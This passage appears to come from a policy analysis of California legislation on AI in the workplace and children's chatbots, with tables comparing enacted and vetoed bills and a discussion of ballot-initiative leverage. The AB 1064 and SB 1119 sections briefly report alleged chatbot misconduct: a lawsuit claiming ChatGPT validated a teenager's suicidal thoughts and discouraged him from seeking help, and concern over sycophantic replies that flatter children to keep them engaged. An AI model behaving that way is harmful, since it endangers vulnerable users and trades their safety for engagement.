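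The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. Under the final version, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

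In early 2026, labor leaders also put a new kind of pressure on Newsom by saying that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect whether they supported him for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven, after vetoing several union-backed AI bills in 2025. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Besides SB 947, he approved limits on using AI to infer workers' emotions and a requirement that employers disclose when AI causes mass layoffs.

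The unions had leverage over Newsom without a ballot measure. He could not run for governor again, so they had little to threaten him with in California, but their support could be valuable in a Democratic presidential primary. The threat also required almost no spending. It was less certain than Mactaggart's, because Newsom's signature in September 2026 could not guarantee him an endorsement for 2028. A spokesman for the AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, said after the signings that it was too soon to discuss one.

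The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) credited organizing for the result. Its leverage probably mattered, since Newsom signed most of the slate, not only SB 947, which McNerney had revised to meet his objections. But those revisions must have made SB 947 easier to sign. The federation was just as large when Newsom vetoed SB 7, so its size alone cannot explain why he signed SB 947.

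## 2025 to 2026: Ballot measures on children and AI chatbots

Advocates began using ballot measures as leverage for AI legislation in the debate over children's use of chatbots. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill from Common Sense Media, the children's charity whose lobbying arm had officially sponsored the Consumer Privacy Act. The charity then proposed a ballot measure, as Mactaggart had. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, responded with its own measure, and the two merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint measure never reached the voters, but that September Newsom signed a law based on its framework.

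### AB 1064 and SB 243

Companion chatbots are AI systems that hold sustained, humanlike conversations with a user, as a friend or a partner might. Some companies market them for that purpose, but general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT can behave the same way. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

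- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexual interactions with the child
- putting agreement with the child above accuracy or the child's safety
- keeping the child engaged at the expense of these safeguards

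This was a very strict test. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but a language model can produce almost any text, so it is hard to see how a company could show that no such reply was foreseeable. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made this argument. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes the coalition's example of a question about healthy eating. The answer might help most people but encourage someone with an eating disorder, and the chatbot would not know which kind of person was asking. The coalition concluded that companies would have to bar minors from general-purpose AI.

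The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued. Bauer-Kahan had narrowed the bill on September 5, dropping a limit on training AI with children's data, protections for whistleblowers, and coverage of every product except companion chatbots, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025). The committee listed 23 supporters, including the state's pediatricians and child psychiatrists, and Encode, which was sponsoring SB 53 at the time. The six opponents were all business groups. Two weeks later, nearly 70 organizations supported the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

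The Senate committee listed the bill's author as its source, but the Assembly's analysis lists Common Sense Media as the sponsor, and the charity also describes itself that way. Official records had been no more reliable about who was behind AB 375.

Technology companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against AB 1064 and other measures, according to Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that supported the bill. WIND AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* reported the figure. But this time supporters of regulation also had a connection to the governor. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an event that Common Sense Media helped to host, and called regulation "essential", as Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported.

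Newsom also had a milder bill to consider, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla. It required companies to have a protocol for keeping chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and for referring users to crisis services. If a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

Common Sense Media and the pediatricians had supported SB 243 too, until the amendments of September 4. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew Tech Oversight California's support three days later and gave Padilla four reasons:

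- The amendments weakened the notices to users, and protected only minors whose age a company actually knew.
- They exempted video games and smart speakers.
- They removed independent audits.
- They put off the companies' reports to the state until July 2027.

The pediatricians withdrew as well, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). But CalMatters (2025) reported that CCIA went from opposing the bill to supporting it. CCIA's support is surprising because SB 243 still let people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and technology companies had fought such provisions for years. Perhaps the duties had become light enough that companies did not expect to violate them often. They may also have wanted to give Newsom a bill to sign instead of AB 1064.

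On October 13, 2025, Newsom announced that he had vetoed AB 1064, writing that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His message described SB 243 at length as the state's answer to the risks chatbots pose to children. Jerry Brown had done much the same in 2012, when he vetoed a bill on location data and signed one that the police preferred.

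Newsom also promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026, though he did not say what it should contain. Bauer-Kahan thought AB 1064 would have left room for educational tools and other safe uses. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), it was unclear what changes would satisfy the governor. A sponsor could spend another year on a bill and Newsom could veto it too, so bypassing him with a ballot measure must have looked attractive.

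### Two measures become one

Common Sense Media's measure would have placed new bans on children's use of certain AI systems, allowed families to sue AI companies, and banned phones in schools. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, proposed a measure that largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail.

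That clause made OpenAI's measure an effective reply. OpenAI could defeat Common Sense Media's measure by offering voters a less strict one on the same subject and winning more votes for it, without persuading anyone to vote against protecting children. Common Sense Media's measure would then fail even if it won a majority. In the bargaining model from 2018, a rival measure like this reduces what the proponents can expect from an election, and so the least they should accept in a deal.

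On January 9, 2026, the two sides dropped their separate measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that the charity's founder, Jim Steyer, called the measure the strongest of its kind in the nation's history. But he had given up the phone ban and, more importantly, the right to sue.

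OpenAI's original measure was probably closest to SB 243, the main law then in force, while Common Sense Media's had more in common with AB 1064. The joint text fell between them on most points, but it went further than either bill on audits:

| | SB 243, signed in 2025 | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None, and the rules for minors apply only if the company knows a user's age | From 2027, companies treat users as children unless they reasonably determine otherwise | Companies estimate each user's age range |
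| Design limits | Break reminders, a suicide protocol, reasonable measures against sexual content | No chatbot for children if any listed behavior is foreseeable | No simulated romance or fostering of emotional dependency, and parental controls |
| Audits | None | None | Independent audits, with reports to the attorney general |
| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes, for actual harm | No new right to sue |

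The joint measure would also have banned advertising aimed at children and the sale of their data without a parent's consent. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* describes it as a change to state law, but CalMatters called it an amendment to the state constitution. A constitutional amendment would have needed about 875,000 valid signatures, 60% more than a statute, and would have been much harder for legislators to strengthen later.

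OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million to help get the measure on the ballot, according to two unnamed people in a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That would have been more than three times what Mactaggart's committee had spent by the time he withdrew his initiative in 2018.

### The campaign against the joint measure

Other child-safety groups rejected the compromise. In March more than two dozen organizations, including Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and EPIC, signed an open letter asking OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee and leave the subject to legislators. They said the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' ability to bring claims, according to the technology news site Decrypt. "The main demand here is for OpenAI to withdraw from the ballot," said Adam Billen of Encode.

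The objection about families' claims was especially strong because OpenAI was already being sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and a lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. A company facing such a suit has an interest in the rules on liability, whatever its views on age checks or audits. Common Sense Media had no such interest, but it needed OpenAI's agreement, and in 2018 it had supported a privacy law that lacked a broad right to sue.

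The critics won this argument. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that replaced the measure, says in one place that Common Sense Media and OpenAI "halted the effort" and in another that they put it "on hold", which sounds less final. The two do not appear to have submitted any signatures. By April 14, two months before the withdrawal deadline, business groups were already writing about the ballot proposals in the past tense.

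### SB 1119

Padilla introduced SB 1119, while Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023. Both built on the joint measure's framework, including its age checks, risk assessments, audits and limits on advertising, but they also let families sue, which the joint measure did not. SB 1119 borrowed heavily from Common Sense Media and OpenAI's text, but official records describe the bill as sponsored by its author and don't list either organization as its source.

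In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) named three supporting groups, including Encode but not Common Sense Media, which had joined the list by July. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which had supported AB 1064, was among the opponents in April. In July it offered to support SB 1119 if Padilla added elements of a New York bill based on AB 1064. This suggests that it had opposed SB 1119 because it wanted a stronger bill.

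The business coalition opposed SB 1119 unless Padilla amended it, but its tone was unusually warm. *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the subject's return to the Legislature, "where it belongs". The coalition's members wanted to take part in negotiations, and OpenAI's talks with Common Sense Media had not included them. CalChamber had taken much the same position on AB 375 in 2018.

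The coalition argued that annual audits would be expensive and that prosecutors could win punitive damages without proving harm. It also thought that nobody could reliably apply the bill's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning replies that flatter users to keep them engaged. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, pointed out that legislators had removed audits from SB 243 a year earlier, after the industry objected.

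Padilla and his coauthors changed the bill considerably over the summer:

| | Late June 2026 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to a child | Alert a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm | If suicide or self-harm is an imminent threat, alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line |
| Harmful behavior | Prevent a list of behaviors, including excessive sycophancy | Take "reasonable measures" to prevent a longer list, including simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance |
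| Advertising in chats | Banned | Allowed if labeled and based on the current session, not on a profile of the child |
| Audits | Every year, once the attorney general has adopted rules | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots, and none until 2032 for companies with under $500 million in revenue |
| What the attorney general receives | The full audit report | A summary, and the full report on request for cause |
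| Lawsuits by families | Actual and punitive damages, for any violation | Actual damages only, for violations of the main safeguards |

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also lets families sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress." Families cannot use the act to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a limit similar to the one legislators added to AB 375 at the last minute. But SB 1119 amends only one section of SB 243, so the older law's right to at least $1,000 per violation appears to remain alongside the new one.

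Most of these changes favored the companies, but the list of forbidden behavior grew. A teachers' union had asked for a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children, and committee staff had suggested that Padilla meet such requests by following the New York bill. The final text bans chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship with the child, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. It does not ban friendliness in general, which would be very hard to define.

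The strictest design limits remained after the summer. The default settings limit a child's chatbot use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. A company must use the age signals that another new law requires phones and computers to provide, or give every user the protections meant for children. It must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027.

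If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets the company connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting parents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) makes the law sound stricter, saying the company will have to alert parents. If the company learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

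The Senate approved the final version 39–0 on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, as Adam's Law. Raine's parents supported it, as did OpenAI, which said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." OpenAI had publicly endorsed age checks, audits and parental controls in January, so campaigning against them in August would have been hard to explain. By then Padilla had also dropped punitive damages, probably the provision that OpenAI, already facing lawsuits, feared most.

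### Did SB 1119 answer the veto?

SB 1119 addresses the objection in Newsom's 2025 message much more directly than SB 53 addressed his objections to SB 1047. AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot from children because of what it might foreseeably do, while SB 1119 lets children use it if the company takes reasonable measures against the listed behavior. A developer can comply without proving that its model will never give a harmful reply.

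Some companies may keep children out anyway. A business that bars minors from its chatbot avoids most of the law's duties, though it still has to check ages. Character.AI, a popular companion service, had already announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits. A small company might reasonably decide that time limits, parental controls and the risk of being sued would cost more than teenage users bring in.

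Newsom's dislike of bans also had limits. On the same day as SB 1119, he signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. EFF had urged him to veto the bill because it would in effect ban social media for everyone under 16. In his 2025 message, he had defended minors' access to AI partly because they would need to learn how to use it, an argument that applies less well to infinite scroll.

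A court challenge could still undo part of SB 1119, as NetChoice's lawsuit did with the children's design code. The Assembly committee's staff expected the new law to hold up because a chatbot has no free-speech rights and its replies are not a message anyone chose to send. A federal judge in Florida had rejected Character.AI's request to dismiss a lawsuit on First Amendment grounds, but the case settled before a higher court could rule. People also have a right to receive information, and staff conceded that the law on AI output is still developing. SB 1119 regulates what a chatbot may tell a child, so it is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than a privacy law would be.

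### OpenAI as a proponent

Parts of the 2018 bargain recurred. A ballot proposal gave legislators a ready framework, business groups preferred a bill they could help amend, and the proponents gave up a broad right to sue. The timing differed. Mactaggart withdrew a qualified measure hours after Brown signed the substitute bill. Common Sense Media and OpenAI abandoned theirs months before SB 1119 passed, apparently without signatures. The Legislature held its final vote two months after the withdrawal deadline, so Newsom could have issued another veto without a pending measure going to voters.

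Other pressures could explain why he signed. He had promised a bill in his 2025 message, and by 2026 several families had sued chatbot companies over deaths or injuries. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to the major developers about harmful conversations with children. Some law on the subject was likely in 2026 even without a ballot proposal.

In 2018 Google and Facebook could fight Mactaggart's initiative or lobby legislators for a weaker substitute, but they could not change its text. By filing its own measure, OpenAI gained a say over the text that Common Sense Media would put to voters, which no longer included the right to sue. The measure might also have protected OpenAI from future legislatures, as Proposition 22 had protected the ride-hailing companies, but a measure carrying the name of a respected children's charity would have been much harder for opponents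 to attack.

Critics had usually objected to giving up a public vote, as Consumer Watchdog did in 2003 and Media Alliance did in 2018. In 2026, Encode and its allies instead demanded that OpenAI give one up, because they expected legislators to produce a stronger law than the company would agree to. They were right about lawsuits, since SB 1119 gives families a right to sue that the joint measure lacked.

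The ballot campaign may have helped the advocacy groups on audits. Industry lobbying had removed audits from SB 243 in September 2025, and four months later OpenAI endorsed a measure that required them. The lawsuits and bad publicity may partly explain that change, but OpenAI also faced a rival initiative from Common Sense Media that it could not be sure of beating.

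## What separated the enacted bills from the vetoed ones

No single feature separates the bills that became law from those that failed. Both had similar sponsors, large coalitions did little better than small ones, and most of the laws passed without a petition behind them. Bills most often became law when their main opponents had stopped trying to kill them, but that may be a sign that a bill was going to pass rather than a reason it did.

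### The cases side by side

The table below covers 21 bills that would have put new duties on companies or the police over personal data or AI. Each had an outside sponsor or a petition behind it, or came directly before or after a bill that did. AB 375 appears twice because its 2017 and 2018 versions were in effect different bills. The coding follows these rules:

- The sponsor is whoever did most to bring the bill about, even if official records list someone else.
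- A bill has ballot leverage only if its backers held enough signatures during the final votes and could still choose between the bill and the ballot.
- Allies are "broad" if they included an important group from outside the sponsor's own field, such as technology companies backing a privacy bill.
- Votes are the last ones on the floor, with the Assembly first unless the entry names a house.
- A question mark means the coding is doubtful, and a dash means the point is unclear.

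| Bill | Sponsor | Ballot leverage | Allies | Main opponents at the end | Main concessions | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 773 (2002), financial privacy | Author? | No? | — | Banks, insurers | — | Three short in the Assembly | Died |
| SB 1 (2003), financial privacy | Larsen's coalition | Yes | Broad | Dropped their opposition | Weaker rule for affiliates | Passed both houses | Enacted |
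| SB 914 (2011), phone searches | Advocacy group | No | — | — | — | Senate 32–4 | Vetoed |
| SB 1434 (2012), location data | Advocacy groups | No | — | Police? | — | 63–11, 33–3 | Vetoed |
| SB 467 (2013), stored messages | Advocacy group | No | — | — | — | 73–3, 34–1 | Vetoed |
| SB 178 (2015), digital searches | Advocacy groups, newspapers | No | Broad | Prosecutors and sheriffs withdrew | Evidence and deletion rules | 57–13, 34–4 | Enacted |
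| AB 375 (2017), broadband privacy | Author? | No | Broad | Internet providers, Chamber of Commerce | — | No final vote | Died |
| AB 375 (2018), consumer privacy | Mactaggart | Yes | Narrow? | Preferred it to the initiative | Most private lawsuits | 73–0, 36–0 | Enacted |
| AB 1760 (2019), stronger privacy act | Advocacy groups | No | Narrow? | 27 groups | — | No floor vote | Died |
| SB 561 (2019), privacy lawsuits | Attorney general | No | Narrow? | Nearly 60 groups | — | No floor vote | Died |
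| AB 3119 (2020), data collection | Advocacy groups? | No | — | — | — | — | Died |
| AB 2273 (2022), children's design code | Advocacy group | No | Narrow? | Technology associations | — | None against, 33–0 | Enacted |
| SB 362 (2023), data brokers | Advocacy group | No | Narrow? | Data brokers, advertisers | — | Passed both houses | Enacted |
| SB 1047 (2024), frontier AI | Advocacy groups | No | Broad | OpenAI, Google, Meta, House Democrats | New regulator, penalties before harm | 48–16, 30–9 | Vetoed |
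| AB 3048 (2024), browser signals | Privacy agency | No | — | — | — | Passed both houses | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025), frontier AI | Advocacy groups | No | Broad | Softened? | Audits, most of the penalty | 59–7, 29–8 | Enacted |
| AB 566 (2025), browser signals | Privacy agency | No | Broad? | None listed | Mobile operating systems | Passed both houses | Enacted |
| SB 7 (2025), automated firing | Unions | No | Narrow? | Business groups | Several amendments | Senate 28–9 | Vetoed |
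| AB 1064 (2025), children's chatbots | Advocacy group | No | Broad | Trade groups, OpenAI | All products except companion chatbots | 60–8, 31–6 | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (2026), automated firing | Unions | No | Narrow? | About 50 organizations | Notices, customer ratings | 53–14, 28–10 | Enacted |
| SB 1119 (2026), children's chatbots | Author? | No? | Broad | Softened, with OpenAI in favor | Punitive damages, yearly audits | Senate 39–0 | Enacted |

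SB 1119 is the most important doubtful case because its framework came from a ballot proposal that apparently never had any signatures. SB 773 is doubtful for a similar reason, since Larsen's campaign apparently had money by then but no signatures.

Lists of allies and opponents are also unreliable. IAPP reported that Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California received public credit for helping to craft AB 375. Yet that night she said the act "utterly fails" to give people the protections they deserved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 53* (2025) that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

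The vote totals understate dissent because members who dislike a bill can choose not to vote. LegiScan lists 14 Assembly members as not voting on SB 53, twice as many as voted no.

Five of the 12 failed bills died in the Legislature, and the governor vetoed the other seven. Statewide, about seven bills died in the Legislature for every veto in 2023 and 2024. The table still leaves out most of the bills that died with little notice, because few people write about bills that never get a hearing.

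### Sponsors and allies

Several sponsors had some bills fail and others become law. The privacy agency and the labor federation each had one bill vetoed and one enacted. Encode and Economic Security California Action failed with SB 1047 but succeeded with SB 53, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse failed with AB 1760 but succeeded with SB 362. The type of sponsor cannot explain why two bills from the same sponsor ended differently.

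Advocacy groups won four of 11 times, and public bodies won one of three. Kroeger found that bills from state agencies and local governments usually pass easily, but many of those were technical bills that nobody opposed. The two rich individuals, Larsen and Mactaggart, both won, but both also had petitions, so the table can't separate the effect of their money from the leverage the petitions gave them.

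Bills backed by broad alliances did only slightly better than those backed by narrow ones. Five of the eight with broad support became law, compared with four of the seven with narrow support. Unions, film stars, startups and leading scientists supported SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. AB 375 passed in 2018 with five listed supporters, after an earlier version covering broadband had failed with about 40.

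The missing entries could change this result. All six bills whose alliances are unclear failed, probably in part because successful and famous bills are better documented. If all six had narrow support, broad alliances would have won 63% of the time and narrow ones 31%. If all six had broad support, the figures would be 36% and 57%.

Alliances can also depend on how a group pursues its goal. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy criticized the joint chatbot ballot measure, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis shows that by July the group supported SB 1119, although that bill built on the measure's framework.

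### Divided and undivided opponents

A split in the affected industry was neither sufficient nor necessary for a bill to become law. The governor vetoed SB 1047 even though xAI and, more cautiously, Anthropic favored it. The children's design code and the Delete Act both became law despite opposition from the main associations of the companies they covered.

The outcomes in the table correspond more closely to whether the most important opponents still wanted to stop the bill. For six of the nine laws, those opponents had withdrawn, preferred the bill to an alternative, asked only for amendments or never organized. None of the 12 failures is a clear example of this, though the record is unclear for four. The three laws that passed despite continued opposition were the design code, the Delete Act and SB 947.

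If the outcomes were shuffled at random, all six of those bills would become law only about once in 650 tries. That figure means much less than it seems to, because whoever drew up the category already knew how each bill ended. Opponents may also relent because they expect to lose. In 2018 the Chamber of Commerce accepted AB 375 because it feared the initiative, so its change of position was largely due to Mactaggart's leverage. In 2015 the prosecutors had both a Supreme Court ruling against them and better terms in the bill. A sponsor can offer concessions to soften its opponents, but it can't count on events like the initiative or the court ruling.

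### Vetoed bills and their successors

In five pairs of bills, both bills cover roughly the same subject. The same governor decided both bills in each pair, so his general outlook cannot explain the difference in outcome.

| Vetoed bill and successor | Same author | Main change to the text | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 467, SB 178 | Yes | Covered more, but let judges delay notice to suspects | Supreme Court ruling, Snowden's disclosures, support from technology companies |
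| SB 1047, SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure instead of liability and a ban on unsafe releases | The governor's expert report, Anthropic's endorsement |
| AB 3048, AB 566 | Yes | Dropped mobile operating systems | Nothing obvious |
| SB 7, SB 947 | Yes | Dropped some notices and limits on customer ratings, but required corroboration | Unions linked their presidential endorsement to AI bills |
| AB 1064, SB 1119 | No, but Bauer-Kahan coauthored the second | Reasonable precautions instead of a ban on foreseeable harm | More lawsuits, the abandoned ballot measure, OpenAI's support |

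The browser bills are the clearest evidence that narrowing a bill helps it get signed, because in the other pairs outside circumstances changed along with the text. The agency removed one kind of product but kept the basic duty, and the governor signed the new version a year later.

SB 178 is the best counterexample, because Brown signed it even though it covered more than any of the three bills he had vetoed. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 even though Bauer-Kahan had cut it back to companion chatbots. That change had gained votes, since three members who had voted against the earlier version then voted for the narrower one, according to the roll calls in the Assembly's veto analysis.

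"Narrow" can also refer to different kinds of change, so calling all of these bills narrower makes the strategy look more consistent than it was. AB 566 covered fewer products, while SB 53 placed lighter requirements on the companies it covered. SB 1119 banned more kinds of behavior than AB 1064 but held companies to a more lenient standard.

Legislative staff could not predict how much narrowing would be enough either. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry, and a year later it called SB 53 "very light-touch". Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 wrote into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. A sponsor's staff or a friendly committee will usually describe a bill as modest, so these descriptions are weak evidence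 of how modest the bills were.

All five pairs ended in a law, but that doesn't mean vetoed bills usually succeed on a second attempt. Sponsors choose which bills to bring back, and they are more likely to try again when the governor has seemed open to a revised version. People also remember a vetoed bill better if its successor became law.

### The governor's preferences

Support in the Legislature did not predict the governor's decision. AB 1064 received 60 votes in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, slightly more in each house than SB 53. SB 7 and SB 947 each received 28 votes in the Senate, one more than an override needs, but the Senate let the veto of SB 7 stand in March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026).

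Newsom's veto messages offer one way to test whether one can predict which bills he will sign. SB 947 met two of his three objections to SB 7, and SB 1119 answered his main objection to AB 1064. SB 53 fits this pattern less well, because it clearly met only one of his objections to SB 1047. A sponsor that had treated that veto message as a list of required changes would have written a broader bill than SB 53, with rules that depended on how people used a model.

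A governor may also leave some of his reasons out of a veto message. CalMatters (2025) noted that Newsom usually cites bad policy, redundancy or cost, but also blocks bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. Industry Insider, a news service on government technology, reported that the state's Department of Finance raised concerns about AB 1064's cost in August 2025. Because the department answers to the governor, this was an early warning for the bill's sponsor. The veto message does not mention cost, however.

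Newsom's warning about an unintended ban echoed the bill's opponents. One of them had told legislators that the bill could "unintentionally block children and teens" from useful tools, according to Industry Insider. Newsom may have agreed with the industry on the merits or given way to its pressure. His message would probably have looked much the same either way, so it is hard to separate his preferences from the industry's influence.

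### Ballot leverage

Both bills with clear ballot leverage became law, but so did seven of the other 19, so leverage was not necessary. Expensive threats also do not always work. Legislators passed AB 5 despite the ride-hailing companies' pledge, though that threat was not backed by signatures and does not meet the strict definition of ballot leverage.

AB 375 is the best evidence that leverage matters, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal also came between its 2017 and 2018 versions. No senator voted against the final act, but some had serious doubts. Government Technology's *California Passes Major Privacy Bill Averting a Ballot Showdown in November* (2018) quotes Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson calling payment for privacy "a dangerous and slippery slope". In an ordinary year, senators with such doubts could have held the bill back and asked for amendments.

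### Research on the threat of initiatives

Political scientists have studied initiative threats mainly by comparing American states that allow initiatives with states that do not. Elisabeth Gerber's *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996) begins with a model in which possible policies lie along a line. Legislators prefer one point on that line, and the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, prefers another.

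Suppose the strictness of a privacy law runs from 0 to 100, legislators want 20, and the median voter wants 70. Suppose also that an initiative campaign is worth its cost only if the law is more than 30 points away from what the median voter wants. Legislators can then prevent an initiative by passing a law at 40, without anyone having to collect signatures. If a campaign were so expensive that it was worth its cost only for a gap above 60 points, legislators could stay at 20. The threat of an initiative would also change nothing if legislators already wanted 50.

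Gerber tested the idea on laws requiring a parent's consent for a teenager's abortion. She used logistic regression to account for other differences between states and found that laws in the initiative states matched the median voter's preference more closely. Wikisum's *Legislative response to the threat of popular initiatives*, a set of graduate students' notes, adds that the effect did not require frequent initiatives.

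Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin found no such effect in a study published the same year. According to Wikisum's *Gun behind the door*, they used opinion data to score how liberal or conservative each state's residents were. They found that policy did not follow opinion more closely in initiative states than in other states.

Gerber measured whether a state did what its median voter wanted on a single issue, while the other study used a general liberalism score. That score can show that liberal states tend to have liberal policies, but not whether a state follows its majority on a particular question.

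In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, John Matsusaka of the University of Southern California studied ten prominent issues in all 50 states, 500 cases in all. States followed the majority in 59% of them, and he calculated that random choices would have done so about half the time. An earlier version of the study found that states with direct democracy were 17 to 19 percent more likely to follow the majority.

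The gap was much wider on issues where the public largely agreed. Matsusaka found that when at least 80% of people were on one side, 82% of initiative states followed the majority, compared with 46% of other states. He could not trace many of the differences to measures that had appeared on the ballot, so they apparently came from legislators' decisions. Legislators may have feared that voters would overrule them, or they may have learned what voters wanted from other ballot results.

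Some legislators clearly see initiatives as a constraint. After successful campaigns on marijuana, the minimum wage, Medicaid and abortion, legislators in several states advanced laws that make direct democracy harder to use (Matsusaka 2025).

These studies make it more plausible that a petition helped AB 375, but they do not test that claim. California legislators and governors considered every bill in the table under the same general threat of an initiative, and whether a particular petition adds to that threat remains unknown. Initiative states also differ from other states in history and politics, and statistical adjustment may not remove those differences.

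The research concerns the median voter's preferences, which may differ from an advocacy group's. A group with an unpopular cause gains little from a right to petition. Popularity is not enough either. Polls favored SB 1047, but nobody was preparing to take it to the ballot.

### What the counts can prove

The perfect record of the bills with ballot leverage is weak evidence that leverage helped, because the sample is small. In a hypothetical set of 11 bills, seven become law, including all three with leverage and four of the eight without it. If leverage made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the seven laws would be 7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9, or about 21%.

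In the table, nine of the 21 bills became law, including both bills with leverage. By the same calculation, the chance of both passing if leverage made no difference is 9/21 × 8/20, or about 17%. This was the most favorable result possible for leverage, so with only two such bills, the test could not have found strong evidence even if leverage always worked.

Reasonable changes to the count move the result a long way:

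| How one counts the bills | Laws with leverage | Laws without leverage | Chance of a split at least this favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 bills | 2 of 2 | 7 of 19 | 17% |
| Only bills that reached a governor | 2 of 2 | 7 of 14 | 30% |
| SB 1119 had leverage | 3 of 3 | 6 of 18 | 6% |
| SB 773 had leverage | 2 of 3 | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| Both SB 1119 and SB 773 had leverage | 3 of 4 | 6 of 17 | 19% |
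| One entry for each campaign | 2 of 2 | 7 of 9 | 65% |
| 49 deaths in the Legislature instead of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 63 | 2% |

The last row shows the result if the table had seven bills that died for every veto, the statewide ratio, and none of the added bills had leverage. The effect of leverage then looks strong, although the row adds no information about the two bills that had it. Anyone could get a strong result by adding obscure failed bills.

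Counting campaigns instead of bills has the opposite effect. The calculation treats every bill as a separate test, but Leno's four bills were one long effort by mostly the same groups. Grouping the 21 bills by subject gives 11 campaigns, nine of which produced a law. By this count, leverage hardly affects whether a group eventually wins, though it may affect how soon it wins and how much it gets. Supporters of the two failed campaigns, for AB 1760 and SB 561, got part of what they wanted when voters passed Proposition 24.

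### Who can threaten a ballot measure

Even a much larger table would have a selection problem, because sponsors do not get ballot leverage at random. They need money for signatures and a cause that voters are likely to support, and both would help a bill become law even without a petition.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 80% of 40 bills for popular causes pass, as do 30% of 60 bills for less popular ones. Ten of the popular bills have petitions behind them, but the petitions have no effect. Eight of those ten pass, or 80%, compared with 42 of the other 90 bills, or 47%. A researcher who compared the two rates would credit the petitions with a 33-point advantage that came entirely from popularity.

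Comparing bills with and without petitions may also understate how much petitions help, because sponsors may use them mostly for bills that face unusually strong resistance. A petition is slow and expensive, so sponsors usually try one after a bill has failed. Larsen's campaign followed the failure of Speier's first bill, and Common Sense Media filed its measure after Newsom vetoed AB 1064.

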